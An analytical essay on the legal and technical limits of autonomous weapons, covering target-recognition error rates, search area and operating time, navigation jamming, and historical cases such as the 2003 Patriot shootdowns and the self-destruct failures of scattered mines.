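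The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, illustrates the problem with makers' claims. In 2018 its manufacturer, STM, advertised an autonomous mode, and its video showed the software selecting a parked pickup truck, which the drone then struck. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. STM later described strikes as entirely the operator's work. Bode and Watts think the company most likely changed its description of the drone without changing the drone. They also note that the panel never explicitly stated whether the drones were in autonomous mode or whether they killed anyone.

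### Field evidence from Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have since used drones in enormous numbers, but image recognition usually plays a small part in them. Of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine contracted for in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, according to a count by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS (Breaking Defense, 2025). That guidance steered the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), written for the Institute for the Study of War, found that people were still identifying the targets in June 2025.

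According to Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter, Ukraine adopted this kind of guidance on a large scale for short-range drones in 2025 and for longer-range ones in 2026, mainly because it keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, programmers in Ukraine's National Guard described their systems as having "task-level autonomy", which covers tracking, navigation and locking on. Similarly, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves. Their software needs only to keep tracking a vehicle that a pilot has already chosen.

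The best-documented exception is a Russian drone, the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says Russia has "likely" fielded it as a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but no parts for an operator's link. But Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports a statement by Ukrainian military intelligence that an operator can fly the drone by video, so there may be several versions. If a drone has no link, nobody can have approved its target in flight, but it is hard to tell from the wreckage what its software would have accepted as a target.

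According to The Insider, the drone in the July 2026 strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia never reached the propane tanks that its software had reportedly learned to recognise, because it failed to steer around a building and exploded nearby. The three deaths were therefore not a clear case of a sensor accepting the wrong object, but they do show that a correct target profile does not protect people if the weapon hits something on the way. Evidence that this drone was autonomous is partly indirect. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), an account of the New York Times investigation, notes that Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones from the attack, and that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

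Claims of autonomous attacks on soldiers are weaker still. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) repeats a claim that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. It comes from a drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Video can also mislead. Russia's ZALA Aero credits its Lancet munition with hitting fast-moving targets such as naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

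These accounts mostly concern whether a person approved the strike. The commander would also want an independent figure for how often the software accepts the wrong object, but published figures are hard to find. Calibre Defence plausibly judges that armoured vehicles and howitzers are easier for software to recognise, because they look unlike anything else a drone is likely to meet. Both armies also travel to the front in civilian vehicles, which software could hardly tell apart from other civilian vehicles without seeing uniformed soldiers climb in.

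### When the sought type is rare

Even a weapon with a good recogniser can attack mostly the wrong things. Suppose a munition passes over 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are the type the commander wants to attack. If its software accepts 90% of those 20 and 2% of the other 980, it accepts 18 right vehicles and about 20 wrong ones. If the weapon attacks whatever it accepts, fewer than half of the vehicles it attacks will be the intended type.

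A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this software as 98% accurate, because it classifies about 978 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. That figure is high mainly because most of the vehicles are of other types and the software correctly leaves them alone. The commander needs a different number, the share of accepted vehicles that are of the right type. If *p* is the share of the sought type among all the vehicles seen, *t* the rate at which the software accepts that type and *f* the rate at which it accepts everything else, then

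share of right engagements = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With invented numbers, the formula shows which improvements help.

| Sought type per 1,000 vehicles | Accepts of the sought type | Accepts of the rest | Right engagements | Wrong engagements | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2% | 18 | 20 | 48% |
| 20 | 100% | 2% | 20 | 20 | 51% |
| 20 | 90% | 0.2% | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 200 | 90% | 2% | 180 | 16 | 92% |
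| 2 | 90% | 2% | 2 | 20 | 8% |

Perfect recognition of the sought type hardly changes the result. Cutting wrong acceptances to a tenth, or sending the same weapon to a place where the sought type is common, changes it greatly. With the original software, at least 22 of every 1,000 vehicles must be of the sought type for more than half of the engagements to be right. Article 36 also says that when a weapon strikes once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are around. A test result from a firing range, where most objects are targets, therefore cannot simply be applied to a public road.

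The calculation makes simplifying assumptions. Some of the wrongly accepted vehicles might be enemy lorries, which are also lawful targets, though the commander has not assessed them. Errors also tend to cluster. A 2% rate of wrong acceptance across 1,000 vehicles could mean that the software accepts 20 out of 50 tractors and nothing else, in which case the weapon would make many more errors than expected at harvest time and far fewer in a desert. The example also assumes one look at each vehicle. If the munition saw every vehicle five times, with a separate 2% chance of error each time, it would wrongly accept nearly 10% of them at some point. Repeated looks at the same vehicle are likely to give similar results, so the true figure would be between 2% and 10%.

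IHL does not set a permitted error rate. But if a commander could have worked out beforehand that most of her engagements would probably hit something other than the intended targets, she would find it hard to argue that she had directed the attack at a specific objective, such as radars or tanks.

The same arithmetic applies to human observers, and a tired soldier with a poor camera might do worse than the software. But a person who suspects a mistake can sometimes wait, follow the vehicle or ask another unit. That takes time and another source of information, and American Patriot crews had little of either in 2003.

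### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq and killed its pilot.

The battery that hit the Tornado was firing at a narrow, plainly military type of target. Its main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, and its rules also let it defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the error lay in the profile used to recognise these missiles (UK Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). Patriot's software classified an object by its flight path and other characteristics, and by whether it answered a coded radio signal used to identify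 friendly aircraft. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many models available worldwide and were "very broad", and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraqi weapons.

The friend-or-foe signal is a real example of a profile with an exception (attack x unless y is present), which Article 36 discusses in the abstract. People sometimes propose such exceptions to protect civilians, for example by having a weapon hold fire when its sensor detects an ambulance. Article 36 objects that this puts the burden on civilians to identify themselves, when the law presumes that people and objects are civilian. The Tornado could not identify itself. The board concluded that its transponder, the device that answers the signal, had a fault unknown to the crew, probably a power failure.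 The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Without either signal, the friendly aircraft's failure to reply counted as evidence that it was a missile.

The crew made the decision to fire, so Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon here. (The board uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters.) Human approval did little to correct the error. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Almost all their evidence came from the system whose classification they were supposed to check.

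More reviewers did not help in the other case either. According to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* recounts that American commanders then barred crews from using fully automatic modes.

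The US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria. The British account is more useful for setting engagement limits, because transponders will sometimes fail and tighter criteria might have spared the aircraft anyway. Tighter criteria might also let an unfamiliar missile through to the crew. But coalition aircraft were flying over Kuwait in large numbers and Iraqi anti-radiation missiles were presumably rare, so even a low rate of misclassification could produce more false targets than real ones. The Tornado's loss doesn't make Patriot a poor weapon overall. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called it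 a "substantial success", as MIT Technology Review reports.

### Decoys and changed conditions

The Tornado matched the wrong profile by accident, but an enemy can also cause a false match on purpose with an inflatable tank or a transmitter that imitates a radar. Article 37 of Protocol I lists decoys among lawful ruses. A decoy usually has to imitate only what the sensor measures, so a transmitter in a field may attract a weapon that reacts to emissions, even though a person would see that there is no radar. A profile that requires agreement between different sensors is harder to deceive, but it will also miss more real targets.

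Decoys near homes are a more serious legal problem than decoys in empty fields, because they affect proportionality. A munition wasted on an inflatable tank in an empty field is a military loss but hardly a legal problem. Suppose a commander accepts some risk to a family in a farmhouse to destroy a radar. If she has reason to think half the transmitters in the valley are decoys, the advantage she can expect from each strike is roughly halved, while the danger to the family is unchanged. An enemy who places decoys among civilians to draw fire may be breaking the law, but this does not release her from her own duties.

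Profiles can also go out of date without any deception. Crews cover vehicles with nets, weld cages onto them and drive them through mud, and snow changes the background. Software trained on summer pictures of clean vehicles may then miss more vehicles of the sought type and accept more of the wrong ones. If winter lowered the acceptance rate for the sought type from 90% to 60% and raised the rate for other vehicles from 2% to 5%, the weapon in the earlier example would accept 12 right vehicles and 49 wrong ones. Error rates measured before a war apply only in conditions similar to those of the test.

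The usual remedy is to retrain the software on recent images. Stepanenko found that models needed retraining for new environments. CSIS calls reliable recognition under rapidly changing conditions a central challenge of battlefield AI, and describes a system for military drones, made by the Russian company Kronshtadt, that automates the cycle of collecting images, checking them, retraining the software and loading it back.

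Retraining may repair the profile, but it also replaces the one that testers and lawyers examined. Article 36 accepts changes between uses if someone has approved the new profile for that weapon and the commander understands it. It rejects changes after activation, because the commander would have made her legal judgement about a profile that the weapon no longer applies. Article 36 also argues that a state would defeat the purpose of the review if it treated a retrained weapon as unchanged because the ability to retrain was part of the weapon when it passed. This is surely right, because the profile determines what the weapon attacks. A full legal review of every update is unrealistic if a unit retrains its drones every few weeks, but the unit could still test each new version against a fixed collection of ambulances, tractors, buses and friendly vehicles, and refuse to use it if it accepts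 more of them as targets than the version the reviewers approved.

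## Setting the search area and the operating time

Once the commander trusts the target profile, she has to decide where in the valley the munition may search and for how long. The two decisions depend on each other, because the longer the munition flies, the older her information becomes and the farther anything mobile may have moved. By the time of a strike, she may know little about an area she knew well at activation.

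### How quickly information goes out of date

Suppose a scout sees a truck and then loses sight of it. If the truck can drive at 40 km/h in any direction, ten minutes later it may be anywhere within 6.7 km of that spot, a circle of about 140 km². After 30 minutes the circle covers about 1,260 km². The general rule is

area = π × (speed × time)²

so three times the delay gives nine times the area.

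| Moving object | After 10 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on foot, 5 km/h | 2 km² | 20 km² | 79 km² |
| Truck, 40 km/h | 140 km² | 1,260 km² | 5,030 km² |
| Warship, 56 km/h (30 knots) | 270 km² | 2,420 km² | 9,700 km² |

These are upper limits. Trucks mostly keep to roads, and on a single known road the uncertainty about a truck's position grows only in proportion to time. A bunker does not move, though the people around it do.

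The delay runs from the last sighting, which may be well before activation. Suppose a drone photographed a target radar 20 minutes before launch. The radar's crew needs ten minutes to pack up and then drives at 30 km/h. The munition takes 15 minutes to arrive and searches for another 15. Its operating time is 30 minutes, but by the end 50 minutes have passed since the photograph, and the radar may have travelled 20 km. In open country it could be anywhere in a circle of 1,260 km². If it had to stay in a valley 4 km wide, the area would be about 160 km².

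A longer search does not necessarily make up for a late start. The ground a munition has covered grows in proportion to time, while the circle in which the truck may be grows with the square of time. If the munition starts searching after a delay *T* and covers *S* square kilometres an hour, it can cover the whole circle only if

*S* ≥ 4π × speed² × *T*

where speed is the truck's. For a truck at 40 km/h and a delay of ten minutes, the munition would have to cover about 3,350 km² an hour. Flying at 150 km/h, it would need a sensor that sees a strip 22 km wide. A receiver that picks up radar emissions might manage that, but a camera that has to recognise vehicles could not. Even this is a minimum, because the truck can drive into ground that the munition has already searched.

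A munition that cannot cover the whole circle the sought truck could have reached may still find a truck, though perhaps a different one. If there is one similar truck in every 10 km², the circle contains about 14 others after ten minutes and 126 after thirty. The sought truck therefore becomes a much smaller share of the objects that might match the same target profile.

A small area limits the number of encounters only if the time is also short. If a munition monitors one road junction for ten hours and 60 vehicles an hour use the junction, 600 will pass beneath the munition. A munition that crosses 100 km² once in half an hour may encounter fewer. But a junction is easier to supervise, because a commander can keep a drone over it and watch what arrives, while nobody can watch 100 km² closely.

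In its position paper, the ICRC recommends limits on area and duration but gives no figures for them. In a later SIPRI study, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) write that the questions states still have to answer include how far in advance and from how far away people may make their legal evaluations.

A single time limit for all attacks would be hard to justify, since more is likely to change in half an hour in a market town than in a desert. The commander can set a limit for a particular attack by considering how old her information will be at the last possible strike and what could have changed by then.

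### Seconds, hours and months

Armed forces already use weapons with very different search areas and operating times. Sensor-fuzed artillery rounds, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons, have some of the shortest operating times. A gun crew fires a BONUS shell, a Swedish and French design, towards a group of vehicles. Over the target area, the shell releases two submunitions. Each spins as it falls, scans the ground and fires a metal slug into a vehicle that matches its target profile. According to the makers, each submunition searches up to 32,000 m², equal to a circle about 100 metres in radius. The search lasts only seconds.

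The user of such a weapon can know nearly everything that matters, because a drone can watch the spot until the gun fires and the shell arrives about a minute later. If a truck drives off during that minute, the submunition will probably find nothing, since a vehicle at 40 km/h crosses the circle in 18 seconds. The shell is then wasted, provided nothing else has driven into the circle.

The search area can be larger when a missile carries the submunitions. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an American design in which an army missile would release six submunitions at ranges of up to 190 miles, each searching for its own armoured vehicle. A person would choose the group of vehicles, but not which vehicle each submunition hit. If the missile took five minutes to arrive, a column travelling at 40 km/h would have moved more than 3 km.

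The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions permits weapons of this general kind if they carry fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target object, and meet certain other conditions. The treaty does not limit the area each submunition may search.

Loitering munitions search for much longer. The radar-hunting Harpy can stay over an area for up to nine hours, according to CEPA, an American think tank that studies European security. In that time a truck could in theory reach any point in a circle larger than Germany, so a sighting at launch is useless by the end. The user has to rely on more general knowledge, such as which armed forces operate radars in the area, whether there is an airport nearby, and where the front line is likely to be that evening. This knowledge stays accurate longer than a sighting, but within nine hours an army can retreat or an airport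 can switch on a standby radar.

The CAPTOR mine, which entered American service in 1979, could operate for months. It was a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. Its sensors listened for submarines and were meant to ignore surface ships, and the capsule released the torpedo when they detected a submarine. Published estimates put the detection range at about a kilometre, which gives a search area of roughly 3 km², though the torpedo could chase a submarine well beyond that area.

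Judged by the formula alone, leaving the mine active for months looks indefensible because the user does not know where any particular submarine is, but she may know a good deal about the area. Hardly any civilians travel in submarines, and that will probably still be true in three months. The main risks are that the mine attacks a friendly or neutral submarine, or that the war changes while the mine is active. An armistice would remove the justification for an attack without changing anything the mine can detect, so it matters greatly whether the mine stops working in time.

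The user of a sensor-fuzed round relies on knowing where particular vehicles are, and this information goes out of date within minutes, but what the user of a deep-water mine knows about the sort of objects ever found there may stay true for years. A long operating time is defensible only with this second kind of knowledge. This fits the view of Boulanin and colleagues that a weapon that operates for long periods needs tighter limits of other kinds, including a narrower target profile, a more restricted area and control over who enters it. A nine-hour search over a populated valley is harder to defend than a three-month wait on the seabed, because few places on land are as empty of civilians as the deep sea.

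### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy had to deal with the link between search area and operating time when it tried to hit warships far beyond the horizon. In the 1970s it adapted the Tomahawk cruise missile for this purpose, giving it a radar seeker derived from the shorter-range Harpoon missile. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the anti-ship version became operational on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983.

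Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a hobbyist's history based mainly on a book by naval historian Norman Friedman, explains why distant targets were difficult to hit. The US Navy wanted the missile to have a range of 250 nautical miles (about 460 km) or more. No sensor on the launching ship could find and identify a target that far away, or correct the missile's course in flight. The Soviet navy used aircraft to spot targets and send updates to its missiles, but American submarines depended on stealth and radio silence.

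The Navy instead combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders into a single picture of shipping. Between reports, the system estimated each ship's position from its last known course and speed. The data typically took several hours to reach the launching ship in the early 1970s, but usually less than an hour in the operational system. The crew then planned a route on which the missile was likely to detect its target and unlikely to detect merchant ships.

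If a warship's reported position was an hour old at launch, an anti-ship Tomahawk flying at about 880 km/h needed another half hour to cover 460 km. At 30 knots, the ship could by then be anywhere in about 21,800 km², an area larger than Wales. Estimates of its course and speed narrowed this area, unless the ship had turned. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a technical entry on the missile family, describes a winding search path that began some distance before the expected position. The missile searched for the enemy's radar signals and used its own radar to lock on. The search used so much fuel that it cut the useful range from 450 nautical miles to about 250 (460 km).

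A missile that attacked the first ship it found would often hit the wrong one. The receiver that detected the target's radar reduced this risk, but only if the target was transmitting. Naval Gazing reports a 1980s simulation in which 17 of 139 missiles (12%) hit the intended ship, when the Navy had wanted 90%. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing. The blog gives no source for the simulation, so the exact figures are uncertain.

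The 53 and the eight are very different in law. Enemy warships are military objectives by nature, so a commander willing to sink any of them could count 70 of the 139 missiles as successes. Hitting neutral ships endangers people outside the war, and about one in ten of the missiles that hit anything hit one of the eight neutral ships. Accepting any enemy warship as a target would not have protected those ships, but a smaller search area, fresher data or a seeker that could recognise neutral ships might have.

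The Navy aimed each anti-ship Tomahawk at a particular ship, so the missile was nominally not an autonomous weapon. But because the ship had probably moved by the time the missile arrived, the missile attacked whichever ship its seeker accepted. A long enough delay can therefore turn a weapon aimed at one target into a weapon that selects among several, which a reviewer who looks only at the user's intent would miss.

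The Navy gave the missile up only partly because it might hit the wrong ship. The poor results caused great dissatisfaction, but some officers and analysts thought that the threat of attack from beyond the horizon would unsettle the Soviet fleet whatever the hit rate. When the Cold War ended, that argument lost most of its force, and the Navy converted the missiles to attack targets on land. The picture of shipping stayed in use, and during the Gulf War of 1990–91 coalition navies used it to decide which vessels to stop and search.

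The Navy is developing a new anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 4* explains that it adds a seeker to missiles that already have a datalink, so the crew don't have to rely entirely on what they knew at launch. The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* describes another current American anti-ship missile, LRASM, which navigates to a general target area and can change its own route on the way. Its users also have to consider how old their information will be when the search begins.

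### Kill boxes

Armed forces already have a common way to limit where and when units may fire. In American doctrine, a kill box is a block of space on a shared map grid. Once a headquarters has opened it, other units may attack targets inside it without coordinating each attack with that headquarters. A "blue" kill box allows attacks from the air, and a "purple" one also allows artillery and other fire from the surface. The order that opens the box sets when it takes effect, and the headquarters can close it again, for instance when its own troops approach. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition divided Iraqi-held territory into boxes about 50 km on a side and sent aircraft to hunt for targets in them.

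A kill box resembles an autonomous weapon's search area and operating time, and its procedures could be useful. Every unit knows the grid, the box has a start and end time, and a named headquarters is responsible for it. Planners can also mark places inside it where nobody may fire. Boulanin and colleagues suggest similar restrictions for autonomous weapons, with the user programming in the locations of schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be.

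The main purpose of a kill box is to stop friendly forces from hitting or obstructing one another. Opening one does not make everything inside a lawful target, so the aircrew still have to identify each target, follow the rules of engagement and consider the harm to civilians. An autonomous weapon has no aircrew, so a commander who used a kill box as its search area would have to make sound judgements on all of these points, for every possible strike, before activating it. She could not avoid this by declaring the box itself to be the target, because Protocol I prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective.

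Planners choose the dimensions of a kill box to suit the grid and the pilots, with little regard for how quickly information ages. A box 50 km on a side covers 2,500 km², and a truck at 40 km/h can cross it in an hour and a quarter. A commander who adopted the same dimensions for an autonomous weapon would be using a size chosen for another purpose.

She would also have to decide whether the munition may follow a target out of the box. If it detects a vehicle just inside the edge and follows it out, the strike takes place somewhere she did not assess. The boundary should therefore apply to the strike as well as to the search, and the munition should break off its attack when the target leaves. Some attacks that would have succeeded will be lost, and an enemy who learns where the boundary lies can shelter outside it.

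### Jammed and spoofed navigation

A boundary on a map restrains a weapon only if the weapon can correctly determine its position. Most drones and many missiles rely on satellite signals for this, and those signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming overwhelms them with noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver calculates a false position and may give no warning.

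If its satellite navigation is jammed, a weapon can fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates position from measured acceleration and rotation. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the position error grows with the square of time, reaching about 440 metres after five minutes and nearly 1.8 km after ten. A commander can allow for this by drawing the programmed boundary inside the real one. In a search area 5 km wide, allowing for five minutes of error on each side leaves a strip about 4 km wide, and allowing for ten minutes leaves only 1.5 km.

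Spoofing is worse because it can also defeat the safeguard. A fail-safe that shuts the weapon down when it leaves its area does not act if the weapon calculates that it is still inside. A boundary check that uses the same satellite signal as the navigation gives no independent protection.

In 2025, jamming was the suspected or claimed cause of two incidents in which drones crossed borders. In August a drone came down in a field in southern Estonia. The country's security service thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone, meant for targets in Russia, that Russian jamming had pushed off course. On the night of 9–10 September, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. The Belarusian general staff said drones had lost their way because of jamming. Polish ministers rejected the idea of an accident, and the number of drones makes one less plausible.

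The Polish case shows a difficulty for any rule that depends on boundaries. A state that crosses a border on purpose can blame jamming, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the crossing was deliberate. The Estonian case is better evidence that a drone can stray by accident. Long-range attack drones of this kind generally fly to coordinates that someone has set, so neither case involved a weapon looking for targets in the wrong country. When these drones lose their way, they tend to hit whatever lies below or run out of fuel.

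An autonomous weapon that strays is especially dangerous because it can still attack anything that matches its target profile. A radar-hunting munition that drifted over a neutral border, for example, might find and attack that country's air-defence radar. The sensor would have worked and the target type would be right, so the only failure would be that the munition left its search area.

A limit on operating time gives some protection when satellite navigation fails, because the weapon's internal clock needs no satellite signal. A munition that flies at 150 km/h and has 20 minutes left can get no more than 50 km from the place where its navigation failed. With nine hours left, it could cover 1,350 km. A commander who expects jamming near a border therefore has good reason to shorten the time, even if her information about the valley is excellent. Or she can choose a weapon that checks its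 position against a second source, such as images of the ground, and stops when the two do not match.

The ICRC says that the user must understand how the weapon will react to spoofing and other countermeasures. It compares this with precision bombs, whose users need to know whether a bomb is guided by satellite signals or by laser to tell which countermeasures will send it astray. For an autonomous weapon, the commander needs to know at least what it does when it can no longer determine its position, and whether it can detect that its position reading is false.

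### Extending the time

There is a serious military case for long endurance. An air-defence crew that hears a munition overhead can switch off its radar, and if the munition must stop after 20 minutes, the crew has a reason to wait until then. If it can stay for nine hours, the crew must either lose the radar or leave the sky unwatched. Aircraft can fly through in either case, so the munition can succeed without hitting anything. Long endurance also reduces the number of launches, each of which may expose the launch crew to attack. If the enemy jams radio links, a munition that can continue by itself may be the only one that works.

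A commander can get some of this benefit without one long period of autonomous operation by launching the munition early and letting it fly to a waiting point, where it cannot attack until she activates it. She then bases her legal judgement on information from the moment the search starts. The flight to the area, during which the weapon poses little danger, no longer counts towards the operating time. Boulanin and colleagues note that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than while it is armed and searching.

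The commander can also set a short operating period and extend it, either by automatic renewal, where the weapon continues unless someone tells it to stop, or by fresh authorisation, where it stops attacking unless someone tells it to continue. The two work much alike while the radio link is good and an attentive person is at the other end. If the link fails, a weapon on automatic renewal keeps attacking when the commander can no longer see what is happening or call it back, whereas one that needs fresh authorisation stops attacking.

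If extending the operating time requires fresh authorisation, an enemy could end every attack by jamming the link when the authorisation is due. This is a real drawback, because the ability to operate without a link is what makes autonomous weapons attractive. But the commander still gets the first period, whose length she chose when her information was good. She loses only the extension, for which she would have had no new information.

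The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions alone, because the legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues while it is under way. If the attack starts at activation, as the ICRC holds, extending the operating time is best understood as a new activation that needs its own assessment. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) note in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that people often call machines "semiautonomous" when they run for a while and then stop to wait for human input. That label should not reassure a reviewer too much, because such a munition still selects its own targets between authorisations.

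Renewing the authorisation also adds little if the officer has no new information. An officer who presses a button every 30 minutes while looking at the same photograph is in effect renewing automatically. To judge whether to extend the operating time, she needs recent information about the whole search area, perhaps from another drone, and enough time to study it. An officer who has to renew 40 munitions, each with its own area, may have neither.

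An intermediate rule would allow a longer operating time over a smaller area. The commander might approve the whole valley for 30 minutes. She might also allow the munition to continue for another hour if the link fails, but only over a closed military zone at the northern end, where she is confident that nothing relevant will change. She would make both judgements before launch. The munition would keep part of its military value under jamming, and the enemy could not end the attack with a jammer alone. However, the munition must be able to find the smaller area, and an enemy who can jam the radio link can often jam satellite navigation too.

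## Making sure the weapon stops when its time is up

A limit on operating time protects people only if the weapon stops when the time runs out. The commander who gives her munition 30 minutes to search relies on a mechanism inside it to end the search, and she needs to know how often that mechanism fails. Armed forces have long experience of this problem with mines, the oldest weapons that fire without an operator. Since 1907, states have had rules on how long a mine may stay dangerous, and people who propose time limits for autonomous weapons often model them on those rules.

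### Naval mines and the one-hour rule

*Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) regulates naval mines that explode when a ship touches them. According to the preamble, governments thought it impossible to ban these mines at the time, so they set rules for when a mine must become harmless. Under Article 1, an unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its moorings, and a torpedo when it has missed its target.

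The one-hour limit on a drifting mine also limits the area it can endanger. In a current of two knots, the mine drifts about 3.7 km in an hour and almost 90 km in a day. A crew that drops mines behind it to stop a pursuer can probably foresee which ships might come within 3.7 km, but not within 90 km. An anchored mine stays where the crew put it, and the convention sets no fixed time limit for it. The belligerents only undertake "to do their utmost" to make such mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must warn shipowners of the danger zone, though they may delay the warning for military reasons.

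The convention applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party to it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a journal article on the treaty's history, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 but did influence customary law. The convention also covers only contact mines, which effectively leaves out modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise. A treaty that defined autonomous weapons by a particular sensor or kind of software could go out of date in the same way.

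### The 30-day and 120-day limits

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), one of the protocols to the CCW, sets the main time limits for land mines. The limits are strictest for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Each of these mines must have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up automatically, and a self-deactivation feature, which makes it inoperable when a component it needs, such as a battery, runs out for good.

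The protocol allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. With the back-up included, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless soldiers fence and monitor the area.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines that just meet these limits, up to 1,000 may remain unexploded after 30 days and up to 10 may still function after 120. The other 990 no longer work as mines but still contain explosive. The two limits together also show how good the back-up has to be:

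share still working = share that fail to self-destruct × share of those whose back-up also fails

If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the backup mechanism can fail in at most 1% of those, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A manufacturer would have to measure the backup's failure rate on mines that had already failed to self-destruct, because whatever broke the first mechanism might also have affected the second. A battery has an advantage as the backup because it runs down even if every other part of the mine is broken, and a mine that needs electricity to detect anything then stops detecting.

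To be 95% confident that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, a tester would need about 3,000 mines, all of which had stopped working by then. For the 10% limit, 29 mines without a failure are enough. The protocol's limits apply to the mines' design and construction, so a higher failure rate in war does not by itself show that anyone broke the rule.

The protocol also has gaps. States could delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they already had. Belarus referred to this clause when it joined in 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". These mines should stop functioning when they no longer serve their military purpose, but the protocol sets no number of days. States later discussed stricter rules for anti-vehicle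 mines, but a United Nations paper from 2006 lists their "active life" among the most controversial issues.

Some mines contain an anti-handling device, which sets them off if somebody tries to move them. The protocol also prohibits self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can keep working after the mine deactivates, since such a mine could no longer stop an enemy but could still kill whoever came to clear it.

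### Scattered mines in Kuwait

During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used about 118,000 scatterable mines, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Nearly all were Gators, a mixture of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines that aircraft drop in canisters. Each mine had a timer set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and a battery that would run out within 120 days. The Pentagon claimed that 99.99% of such mines self-destruct as intended. At that rate, about 12 of the 118,000 would have failed.

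The government of Kuwait hired an American company to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, and the company reported finding 1,977 unexploded American scatterable mines there. The Department of Defense called the company's data unreliable, pointing out that it had reported 746 duds of one anti-tank mine, the RAAM, although American forces had fired only 432. Nobody has resolved this serious discrepancy. But GAO notes that the department's own manager for mines had visited the site and judged the company's recording thorough and accurate, and that the department offered no alternative figures.

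The failure rate appears far higher than claimed even without the disputed mines. The company found 1,046 Gators, and American aircraft dropped 116,770 in the whole war. Even if all of those had fallen in this sector, 0.9% would have failed, about 90 times the claimed rate. The real rate was probably higher, because aircraft also dropped Gators elsewhere. It would be lower only if the company misidentified many objects or American forces used far more mines than they recorded. GAO reports that some Pentagon experts suggested the second explanation.

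A 1998 Army field manual supports the higher figures. It says that 2–5% of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which would be 2,360 to 5,900 of those used in the war. The 99.99% claim also seems to have a basis. Over 14 years, the Pentagon tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground and found no live mines afterwards. That result would be very unlikely if more than about one mine in 22,000 had stayed live under those conditions.

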